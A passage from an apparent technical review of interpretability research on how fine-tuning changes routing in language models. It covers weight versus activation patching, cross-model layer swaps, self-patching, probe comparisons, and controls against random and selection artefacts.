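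E(c) ≈ average over x of [ Σₚ Δθₚ · ∂F(base, x)/∂θₚ ] / [ F(fine-tuned, x) − F(base, x) ]

The sum runs over the component's weights, and Δθₚ is how much fine-tuning changed weight p. The size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect, because a large change contributes nothing if the signal is insensitive to that weight, and changes that push the signal in opposite directions cancel.

For the neurons of the 13-billion-parameter model, the approximation took 28 seconds, compared with about 20 days for exact patching. The approximation became less accurate for neurons as the models got larger. The approximate and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. For the top 20 heads, the overlap was about two thirds in all three models.

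### What each kind of patching can miss

Sun and colleagues compare their method with cross-model activation patching, here from the fine-tuned model into the base model. A short calculation shows how the two differ. Let a component compute f(x; θ) from its input x and weights θ, and let b and t mark the base and fine-tuned (tuned) models. The difference between its two outputs is

f(xₜ; θₜ) − f(x_b; θ_b) = [ f(x_b; θₜ) − f(x_b; θ_b) ] + [ f(xₜ; θₜ) − f(x_b; θₜ) ]

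Activation patching inserts the whole difference, while weight patching inserts only the first bracket, which comes from the component's own weights. The second bracket is what the component inherits from changes in earlier layers.

In the model with a single adapter, every attention head after layer 24 would have a weight-patching score of exactly zero, because its weights never changed. Its activation-patching score could still be large. A head would show this combination if an MLP layer's write had redirected it or if it simply copied a changed value, so comparing the two scores can't separate routing from content either.

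Weight patching can also give a low score to a component whose new weights matter, because it tests whether those weights are enough by themselves. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early neuron so that it writes a new signal, and a later head so that it reads that signal. Copying only the head's new weights into the base model does nothing, because the base model never writes the signal. Copying only the neuron's new weights does nothing if no component in the base model reads the signal. Both components then score zero, even though the fine-tuned behavior needs both changes.

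### From early neurons to later heads

On the task of answering in capital letters, activation patching tended to pick out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to pick out MLP neurons in early layers.

Further tests suggested that the mid-layer heads and early neurons play different roles. Ablating a few of the mid-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. In the layers after the internal signal forms, restoring attention heads again recovered little, while ablating MLP neurons quickly destroyed the behaviour and restoring them brought much of it back. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry the new instruction signal, mid-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into text.

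They then looked for links between the early neurons and the heads. Starting from each of the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching, they used gradients to find the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes most supported the head's input. They compared these neurons with the ones that weight patching had found directly. The figures below are averages over six instruction tasks:

| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average over the top 5 heads | Average over the top 20 heads |
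|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 51% | 37% |

These overlaps are far above chance, but they are not independent evidence because both lists depend on the same weight changes and on gradients of the same internal signal. The tracing score is roughly the part of a neuron's first-order score that passes through one particular head, so neurons with a large first-order score tend to appear on both lists.

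This is still the closest any of these studies comes to showing fine-tuned MLP neurons acting through later heads. The critical heads also attend much more to the instruction in the fine-tuned model than the matching heads do in the base model, as we would expect from routing. The early neurons may have caused this shift by changing the heads' queries or keys. But instruction tuning also changed the heads' own weights, and the tracing score doesn't separate the query, key and value inputs.

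One more measurement with the existing method could separate these explanations. A researcher would copy only the early neurons into the base model and record whether the mid-layer heads attend more to the instruction. Every head would still have its base weights, so any shift in attention would have to come from the copied neurons. Repeating the run with attention frozen at its base pattern would show how much of the internal signal depends on that shift.

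Within the MLP layers, changes to the gate and up-projection weights, which determine when a neuron fires, mattered most. Ranking neurons by either set of weights alone reproduced much of the full ranking, while ranking them by their down-projection weights reproduced much less of it. Restoration worked best with the gate and up-projection combined. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change which neurons are active more than what they output, the reverse of the misalignment models with adapters only on a down-projection.

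MLP weights, especially the gates, also changed more on average than attention weights. At this coarse level, the part of the model that changed most also has the strongest evidence of a causal role. This doesn't contradict the mismatch Li and colleagues report, because they compared whole layers and measured changes in activations. Sun and colleagues don't treat the size of the weight changes as causal evidence.

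The evidence for the hierarchy comes mainly from the capital-letters task, although the division between heads and neurons was similar on the other five. The researchers chose these six tasks because the others in the benchmark didn't give a reliable direction. The individual neurons involved varied between tasks. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, the model usually improved more on that instruction than on the others.

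### Where an edit works best

Before these comparisons, researchers had already studied whether locating a component tells them where to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle MLP layers recall facts, and then successfully edited one of those layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers that causal tracing picked out for a given fact were also the best layers to edit when replacing it. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed, and the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

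The residual stream helps explain this result. If a later head reads a fact at layer 20, an edit can write the new fact at layer 5, 10 or 15, and it will reach the head as long as nothing in between removes it. Tracing looks for where the model normally recalls the fact, while an edit only has to override that recall somewhere before the answer.

Weight patching gives a more encouraging result, perhaps because its test involves editing the model. Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of head and neuron weights into the base models and measured how well the models followed instructions. Weights chosen by weight patching consistently restored more of this ability than weights chosen by activation patching. It therefore seems better to rank components by the effect of their weights when the aim is to change weights.

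They also used the scores to merge several fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B into one model. For each component, the merged model took more from the version with the higher score. In three of the four combinations they tried, this method had a higher average over six benchmarks than all the other merging methods. When they merged a coding model with an instruction-following one, the average was 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the next best method. In the other two wins, the margin was under one point. Shuffling the scores between components and merging again would show how much of the gain depends on having located the right components.

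### Facts that a model has learned but doesn't use

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes how editing methods that reliably update a single fact often fail when a question requires the model to combine that fact with another. It attributes these failures to the model still following reasoning paths that lead to the old fact, because changing one MLP layer leaves those paths in place.

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a similar gap. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. In one example, the model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and was then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at most about 6% of the facts before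 training and at least 97% afterwards, but even after training they correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that chained two facts.

To test whether the model contained the missing information, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. They ran the fine-tuned model on a chained question and stored the residual stream activations at the tokens naming the starting entity ("embryo" in the example). They then reran the question and inserted the stored activations from one layer into a different layer at the same tokens. Because the activations come from the same model and question, they can't add a fact the model didn't already have.

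At the most effective layers, self-patching multiplied accuracy on chained questions by between 2.2 and 6.2 in all six models and both subject areas. The table compares it with two controls on the biomedical questions. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the other inserted an activation from an unrelated fact:

| Model | No intervention | Step-by-step reasoning | Unrelated activation | Self-patching |
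|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

An unrelated activation produced about a fifth of the improvement or less, so most of the improvement depends on the right entity. This control produced a larger share, between 31% and 64%, on a second kind of question, where the model has to find an entity that two facts have in common. On chained questions, step-by-step reasoning produced about 15% of self-patching's improvement in the smallest Qwen model and about 70% in the largest. This suggests that the largest model can sometimes use a new fact once it has written out the intermediate answer.

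Dai and colleagues call their explanation "knowledge–circuit misalignment", meaning that fine-tuning makes the new facts available in early or late layers, but the model combines facts in the middle layers. The most effective patches moved activations from early or late layers into middle ones, which supports this explanation. During training, the set of effective layer pairs grew as the model learned a fact. In the example where the model eventually answered the chained question by itself, the set grew to include unpatched runs. In the example where it failed, the set stopped growing too soon. They suggest that growth stops early because the training loss almost vanishes once the model has memorised a fact.

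The two groups of patches may work for different reasons. Moving a late activation back to a middle layer lets the model process it a second time, which effectively gives the model extra layers. Moving an early activation forward removes whatever the layers in between added at those tokens. Those layers might have been overwriting useful information, in which case the problem would be interference rather than a lack of access. The reported accuracies are upper bounds because they use the layers where patching worked best.

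Dai and colleagues describe the gap as a routing problem, but by routing they mean getting information to the right depth at one token. Self-patching replaces the whole residual stream, including everything that attention and MLP layers have written there. Later attention heads then compute both keys and values from the replacement, so the improvement could be a routing effect, a content effect or both. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the fact was present but unused, but it does not show that any MLP layer failed to route it.

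The researchers also turned the diagnosis into a training method. While fine-tuning on single facts, they added a penalty at the entity's tokens that pulls the residual stream halfway through the model towards its value three quarters of the way through. The later value is a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the weights in the first half. Accuracy on chained questions rose by a relative 95% for two Qwen models and about 20% for two Llama models, and the models still memorised facts as well as before. Applying the penalty to tokens before the entity, or between two late layers, helped little or not at all.

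These gains are relative, so if the starting accuracies were close to those in the table, even the improved models would get most chained questions wrong. But the method provides evidence that patching alone could not, because the trained model needs no intervention when it runs. The best place for an edit can also differ from where the information was found, since the late layers hold a usable version of the fact but the training that makes it useful changes the earlier layers.

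## How do routing effects differ between models fine-tuned from the same base?

Models fine-tuned from one base start with identical weights, so any difference in how they route information must come from the fine-tuning. Comparisons across model families can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Frank's gate head, for example, is in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 13 of Phi-4-mini, but those two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

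The two main views of fine-tuning are that it strengthens circuits the base model already has, and that it builds new dependencies, so that later layers rely on signals that only the fine-tuned earlier layers produce. If the first view is right, an MLP layer that routes in one fine-tuned model should also route in its siblings (other models fine-tuned from the same base), perhaps more weakly, whereas under the second it may route in only one of them. None of the studies below measures the routing effect of a single MLP layer in several siblings, so the evidence comes from attention heads, whole stacks of layers and groups of token positions.

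### Strengthening an existing circuit

The best-known support for the first view comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They used a task called entity tracking to study Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with the right object.

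Path patching revealed a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. Some heads detect the correct object's position in the list, and others pass that position to the last token. The last group, the Value Fetchers, uses the position in its queries to attend to the object and copy it. The position therefore routes the Value Fetchers, much as the repeated-name signal routes the Name Movers in GPT-2.

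The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in each descendant by mean-ablating all the others:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. A new search of the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the heads in the original circuit. Training on arithmetic seems to have kept the original circuit, improved it and added more heads.

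Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. They copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model, running on the same prompt, and measured the base model's accuracy. Patching the Value Fetchers raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially.

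The result for the Value Fetchers is less informative than it looks, because these heads write the answer almost directly to the output and their stored outputs include the benefit of every earlier improvement. The result for the position heads is better evidence about routing, because the base model's own Value Fetchers still had to locate the object. A better position signal probably helped them attend to the right place, but confirming this would require patching attention patterns alone.

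The researchers assumed that all MLP layers take part and left them intact in every test, so the 72 heads in Goat-7B ran with Goat-7B's own MLP layers. Those layers could have produced some of the rise from 66% to 73%, for instance by sharpening the position signal before the Value Fetchers read it.

### The same components with different connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had mostly used tasks that the base model could already do well. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which the base models did badly, and fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. At each of a series of checkpoints they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a circuit containing 5% of all connections. They then measured how quickly it changed:

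change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number of items that changed between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (number of items in the first circuit)

In the three tasks where the main analysis compares rates of change, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. Most of the connections that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

Part of this difference comes from how the circuits are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so an MLP layer could have nine of its ten connections replaced by others without changing the component count. That would be a real change in what the layer does, but a list of important components would not show it.

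The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. When Prakash and colleagues tested their circuit in the descendants, they kept every connection between the chosen heads, so they would not have noticed if fine-tuning had rearranged those connections. The results of Wang and colleagues also don't settle whether routing changed, because a changed connection may feed a head's query, key or value. Sorting the changed connections from MLP layers by which of these inputs they feed would be an easy way to look for new routing effects.

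Giving LoRA adapters a higher rank in layers where more connections had changed improved performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the changed connections are related to where training is useful.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) also found stable components when comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The paper ranked every attention head and MLP layer by how accurately its direct contribution alone would answer questions about medical terms. The same three heads and MLP layer 29 ranked highest in both models for choosing the right definition, and the two full rankings had a weighted correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.59 for deciding whether a term was jargon.

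Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning changed how much the components contribute without moving the knowledge elsewhere. The medical model was worse at recognising jargon (53.1% against 58.8%), mainly because it labelled too many ordinary terms as jargon. But they measured only direct contributions, which may miss a router entirely. The result is evidence that the two models share much of their readout, but only weak evidence about whether they route in the same way.

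### The four-cell test

Testing the second view requires a measure of how much one part of a fine-tuned model depends on changes in another part. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, divides the model at a fixed layer and combines the early layers of either version with the late layers of either version. Let U_B and U_D be the residual streams that the early layers of the base model and its descendant produce, and let L_B and L_D be their late layers. For each of the four combinations, Y is a logit difference:

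Y(U, L) = logit of the descendant's token − logit of the base model's token

To choose the two tokens, Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's then has two effects, one on each stream:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is the difference between them:

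C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the descendant's late layers have about the same effect on either stream. If C is positive, they have more effect on the stream from their own early layers.

In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the late layers have a large effect that hardly depends on whether the early layers were fine-tuned too. On mathematical prompts, they raised the logit difference by 3.43 on the stream from the base model's early layers and by 3.28 on the stream from OpenMath2's own. The interaction is therefore about −0.15, and its confidence interval includes zero.

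Instruction tuning usually gives a different result. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 on the base model's stream and 2.44 on the tuned model's stream. The difference, or interaction, averaged 1.68 and was positive in all five pairs. The tuned late layers made the instruction-tuned model's token the top prediction in 22% of cases on the base model's stream and 51% on the tuned model's stream.

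Writing the interaction out in full shows that it treats the two halves alike:

C = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B)

Swapping the early layers first and comparing the effect under each set of late layers gives the same number. It is positive when the combined effect of the early and late changes exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and negative when the changes partly duplicate or hinder each other.

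### Seven descendants of one base

Zhou ran the test on seven public descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and dividing each model at layer 19 of 32:

| Descendant | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
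| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, so they aren't independent cases. Two other adapters, trained by continued pretraining on code and on biomedical text, had interactions of −0.002 and +0.018 on these prompts. Both had measurably learned their subjects, so further training doesn't always create a dependency between early and late layers. The biomedical adapter's interaction rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts, which suggests that a dependency can be specific to a model's training material.

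Models fine-tuned from the same base can clearly differ a lot in their routing effects, but their exact ranking is less reliable than the narrow intervals suggest. Each model is scored where it first disagrees with the base, and the position and pair of tokens differ from model to model, so the seven numbers come from different comparisons. A model that generally produces larger logits will also tend to have larger interactions. Scoring all seven models on the same set of positions and tokens would remove the first problem.

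### Changing only the cue

The seven models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show what caused the spread. Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the same problems and target answers, with the same adapter settings and number of training steps. Each problem appeared in four versions, which required the answer in plain text, in JSON, in XML or spelled backwards. One adapter in each pair was trained on prompts that requested the format in ordinary language, and the other on prompts that used a made-up code for each format, such as "DAX".

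Both kinds of adapter used the right format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems. Their interactions, however, were very different:

| Base model | Training seed | Ordinary instruction | Made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
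| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Using a code instead of an instruction raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The increase appeared in all six pairs, which is good evidence that the wording of requests during training changes how the early and late layers depend on each other.

The size of the effect is less certain. One seed accounts for much of the Qwen average. When Zhou measured only the target token's logit, without subtracting a competing token's, the Qwen difference fell to 2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. In Llama, two of the three models trained on codes still had negative interactions. The early and late changes in those two models overlapped less than in the models trained on ordinary instructions, but they didn't come to depend on each other.

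Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already evokes the right format in the base model, while a new code needs early layers that have learned to interpret it. He describes this as one possible case of routing and says the interaction doesn't identify a circuit. The interaction could just as easily be a content effect. The base model's early layers haven't learned that "DAX" means JSON, so late layers that receive their stream may lack that information.

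### Narrowing the test to one MLP layer

The four-cell test swaps whole stacks of layers, including all their attention heads and MLP layers, so it can't show whether any one MLP layer routes. The interaction can also be positive without any change in attention. For example, if the fine-tuned early layers write a new signal that a fine-tuned late neuron turns into 2 logits, neither change has an effect alone. The four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the interaction is 2.

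A zero interaction doesn't rule out routing either. The misalignment model with a single MLP adapter in layer 24 has zero interaction wherever the line between early and late layers falls, even if the adapter works entirely by redirecting later heads. If the line comes after layer 24, the base and fine-tuned models have the same late layers, so Δ_B and Δ_D are both zero. If it comes before, their early layers produce the same stream, so Δ_B and Δ_D are equal.

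A researcher could narrow the test in two stages, first swapping only the weights of one MLP layer and keeping all later layers from the base model. Δ_B would be the effect of the layer's new weights on the base model's stream, much like the score that Sun and colleagues compute in Weight Patching. Repeating the swap on the fine-tuned stream would give Δ_D, and the difference between Δ_B and Δ_D would show whether that effect depends on earlier changes.

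The second stage would test what the layer's output does to a later head. Let m_B and m_D be the MLP layer's outputs in the two models, and let H be the head's weights, taken from either model. Everything else comes from the base model, and the new output reaches only the head's query:

R(H) = Y(query receives m_D, H) − Y(query receives m_B, H)

R(H) is the MLP layer's routing effect through that query, and comparing R(H_D) with R(H_B) distinguishes between the two views. If the effect is already large with the base model's head, fine-tuning has used a sensitivity that head already had. If the effect appears only with the fine-tuned head, the MLP layer and the head have changed together, and the dependency is new. The researcher would repeat the measurement for the key, and for the value as a test of content, then run all these measurements on several sibling models with the same prompts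 and answer tokens.

### The same content, read differently

Two checkpoints can also contain the same information and still answer differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained linear classifiers (probes) on the models' activations and compared them with the models' own answers using d′, a measure of sensitivity. A d′ of zero means the probe or model can't tell the two classes apart, and a negative d′ means it ranks them the wrong way round.

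The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ for the models' answers was mostly near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by a further 0.34 on average. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes, so the information was easy to find in the text.

To locate the change, Laubrock exchanged residual streams between base and fine-tuned checkpoints at chosen positions. In Apertus 1.5 8B, supervised fine-tuning had lowered d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. These are the results of exchanging the streams at layer 16:

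| Model that gives the answer | No exchange | Stream exchanged at the text | Stream exchanged at the question after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

By the middle layers, the difference between the checkpoints was in the residual stream at the question tokens, where the model gathers information from the text. In lower layers, the text tokens also contributed to the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the other model tested this way.

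Laubrock calls this a change in "readout", but it happens much earlier than the late-layer conversion that the word has meant so far. It could well involve routing, if heads at the question positions attend to different words of the text after fine-tuning. Laubrock exchanged the attention blocks and the MLP blocks of the early layers separately, and both contributed to the effect. Patching the attention patterns at the question positions would show how much of the effect is due to routing.

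A second task, in which the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", had the opposite result. The probes detected the truth almost perfectly before and after training. The base version of OLMo 2 had a d′ of only 0.80, and the base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus.

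The improvement arose in different places in the two models. In layer 12 of OLMo 2, replacing the base version's stream with the fine-tuned one at only the statement's words transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same exchange never transferred more than 23%, while exchanging the positions after the statement in layer 10 transferred 96%. So fine-tuning did change how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even though a probe could read the truth from both versions, which makes equal probe accuracy weak evidence that two models represent something in the same way.

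Laubrock also trained a set of siblings from the OLMo 2 base model. All of them learned from the same 20,000 conversations, and most also saw about 2,000 extra judgments of news articles:

| Extra training examples | d′ on new news articles | On textbook summaries | On short chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human or AI, correct labels | 4.28 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Human or AI, random labels | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
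| An unrelated judgment of the same texts | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on a small amount of correctly labelled data was enough for the model to answer using information that the base model already had. The same training made its answers on chats worse than chance, probably because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat messages. The probe results at the text positions changed little, so the experiment supports the first view for the text itself. But the adapters covered both attention and MLP matrices, so the experiment can't show which of them learned to use the information.

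*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Probes detected the carried digits in addition problems about equally well in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But when Dalton tried to reverse a carry by patching in activations from a matched problem, none of the 64 test cases gave the predicted answer.

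Dalton also had each checkpoint finish a problem from reasoning that another had written. Accuracy depended mainly on which checkpoint had written the reasoning, and reasoning from the final checkpoint helped all three. In four-cell test terms, the improvement carried over to other models with little sign of an interaction, although here the models exchanged text rather than activations.

### How pretraining sets the route

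If fine-tuning reuses existing circuits, the base model should determine which route a new behaviour takes. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two-layer transformers. Each prompt contained four short strings with answers and a fifth string without one. Within a prompt, the answer was always either the first or the last symbol of the string, and the model had to work out which rule applied.

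Some models were trained on the two rules equally often throughout. Others began with 90% copy-last examples, and that share gradually fell to half. To trace each rule, the researchers changed the answers in the examples to follow the other rule, then restored individual inputs to the second layer from the original run.

In the models with balanced training, restoring the input to the second layer's attention keys fully recovered both rules, while restoring the MLP layer's contribution had no effect. In the models with unbalanced training, the copy-first rule still ran mainly through the keys, but the copy-last rule ran mainly through the MLP layer. Consistent with this, ablating the second layer's attention cut copy-last accuracy to 43% in the balanced models but left it at 99% in the unbalanced ones.

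The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one rule and keep following the other. The balanced models often refused both rules for a time, while the unbalanced ones rarely refused the wrong rule. Patching the fine-tuned models showed that refusal ran through the same parts of the second layer that already mattered for the task. The balanced models used a route through attention keys both before and after fine-tuning, which is the clearest support for the first view at the level of individual inputs.

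The effect through the keys is a routing effect, but the experiment doesn't identify whether the first layer's attention or its MLP layer produced the signal that the keys use. The second MLP layer can't be the router because it is the model's last component. The study also compares models with different pretraining rather than models fine-tuned from the same base. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models learned the task well enough to include. Whether the order of pretraining has similar effects in large language models is unknown.

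### When two models' activations are comparable

All of these exchanges assume that a vector means roughly the same thing in both models, which isn't true of models in general. Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the outputs unchanged but make the activations useless to the original model. Two separately pretrained models may differ in this way. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates usually stay close. The accuracy that the base Llama gained from Goat-7B's activations suggests that the two models were compatible.

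Zhou checked for a rotation directly, using a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. With X_B and X_D as the centred activations of the two models on the same texts, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

Q = argmin over orthogonal Q of ‖X_B Q − X_D‖²

Zhou fitted this map on half the prompts for each of the five model pairs and repeated the four-cell test on the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 without the map and 1.615 with it, so a rotation of the whole space can't explain the result. The interaction also stayed positive in every pair when Zhou moved the dividing line to each tested depth, from 40% of the way through the network to the last layer. But a single map for the whole space mostly fits the directions in which activations vary most. It could miss a mismatch in a few directions with little variation or at a few kinds of token,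 and a routing signal might be confined to those.

Laubrock used two other checks. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs, and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the text positions in three model families, but its medians were between 0.65 and 0.85 at the position where the model answers. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change CKA, so a high value doesn't establish that one model can use the other's activations. CKA is also inflated when there are far more dimensions than texts, as there were here.

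The second check, probe transfer, suits the purpose better because a probe trained on one model works on the other only if the relevant direction has stayed in place. On the authorship task, probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the text positions, but between 0.7 and 1.9 at the last position of the prompt in the upper third of the network. Two models' activations can therefore be comparable at some positions and layers and much less so at others, so researchers need to check the places they intend to patch.

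A model that combines layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version can also behave unlike either. When Laubrock put the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus under the base model's upper layers, d′ on the textbook summaries fell to −0.50, well below both the base model (0.43) and the fine-tuned one (−0.04). With only the first fine-tuned layer, it rose to 0.73, above both. On factual statements, which post-training had hardly affected, almost all the combined models scored between the base and fine-tuned models. This comparison is inconclusive, because the models judged those statements well, and judgments close to chance are much easier to disturb. Laubrock did not run the fairer comparison, which would use a task that fine-tuning had not affected and on which both the base and fine-tuned models score close to chance.

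## What controls separate a causal effect from an artefact?

An intervention can work as planned and still mislead because of self-repair or unnatural activations. It can also mislead if almost any large change would have harmed the model, or if the component looks special only because researchers picked it from many candidates. Controls exist for most of these errors.

### Would a random change do the same?

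The simplest control repeats the intervention on randomly chosen components or directions. If removing 12 random neurons harms the behaviour as much as removing the 12 chosen ones, the effect is general damage. The random set should resemble the chosen one in properties such as depth and output size. *ObserverBench* (2026) compares each of eight selected attention heads with another head from the same layer that shares its keys and values. The researchers picked these controls by their attention and output norm, without looking at their causal effects. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads lowered the correct answer's margin much more than removing the controls.

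For directions, a control vector of the same length may not be enough, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that change the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors shifted the behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three types of control stayed near zero. But each comparison used only 20 control vectors, too few to show how large a rare chance effect could be.

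A single random direction is an even weaker control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction changed the measured outcome by −6.58 percentage points. Steering along the chosen direction had a much larger effect (+23.70 points one way and −17.78 the other), but comparing it only with no steering would have misstated that effect.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes a genomics study in which removing a model's top-ranked heads did not harm it, while removing twenty random heads did. It also points out that most heads can be removed without measurable loss, so showing that removing a chosen head does more damage than removing one unmatched random head proves little.

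Passing a random control doesn't show what the chosen components contribute. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 selected MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B while it answered ten questions about capital cities. This reduced the right answer's margin over the wrong one by 27%, compared with about 0% for 12 random neurons. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Those activations hardly varied between questions, so the neurons carried no detectable information about specific cities.

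Yavuz treats this as a warning about groups of neurons that only look specific. The result is more ambiguous for routing, because the swap rules out the claim that these neurons supply the city's name but doesn't rule out that their constant signal helps later attention heads read it.

Yavuz tested questions that chain two facts by replacing 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the intermediate fact alone. This led to a preference for the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing random neurons' activations never did. But the same control, copying activations from an unrelated chain, also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's margin in the median case. Much of the effect was therefore disruption that didn't require the matching fact.

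Whole MLP layers are harder to match with control layers because a 32-layer model has only 31 others, all at different depths. A more practical control keeps the same layer and varies what replaces its output, such as its output on an unrelated prompt or a random vector of the same length.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose 1,000 heads have no effect, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.32 logits. If a researcher reports only that head, an ordinary significance test will give a small p-value even though the measured effect is noise.

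One control is to choose candidates on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Frank used 24 pairs of prompts for discovery and 120 for confirmation. The gate head in Qwen3-8B ranked 149th by direct logit attribution on the discovery set and 292nd on the confirmation set, so that ranking was unstable. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model, chooses the best one on three prompt templates and scores it on a fourth.

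Another remedy is to estimate how large the best score would be by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels on the prompts, recalculates every candidate's score and records the largest, then repeats this many times. A real effect should exceed nearly all of these maxima. The gate head passed a version of this test in Frank's study, but the test covered only the ten heads in the final comparison, so it doesn't correct for the earlier steps that selected them.

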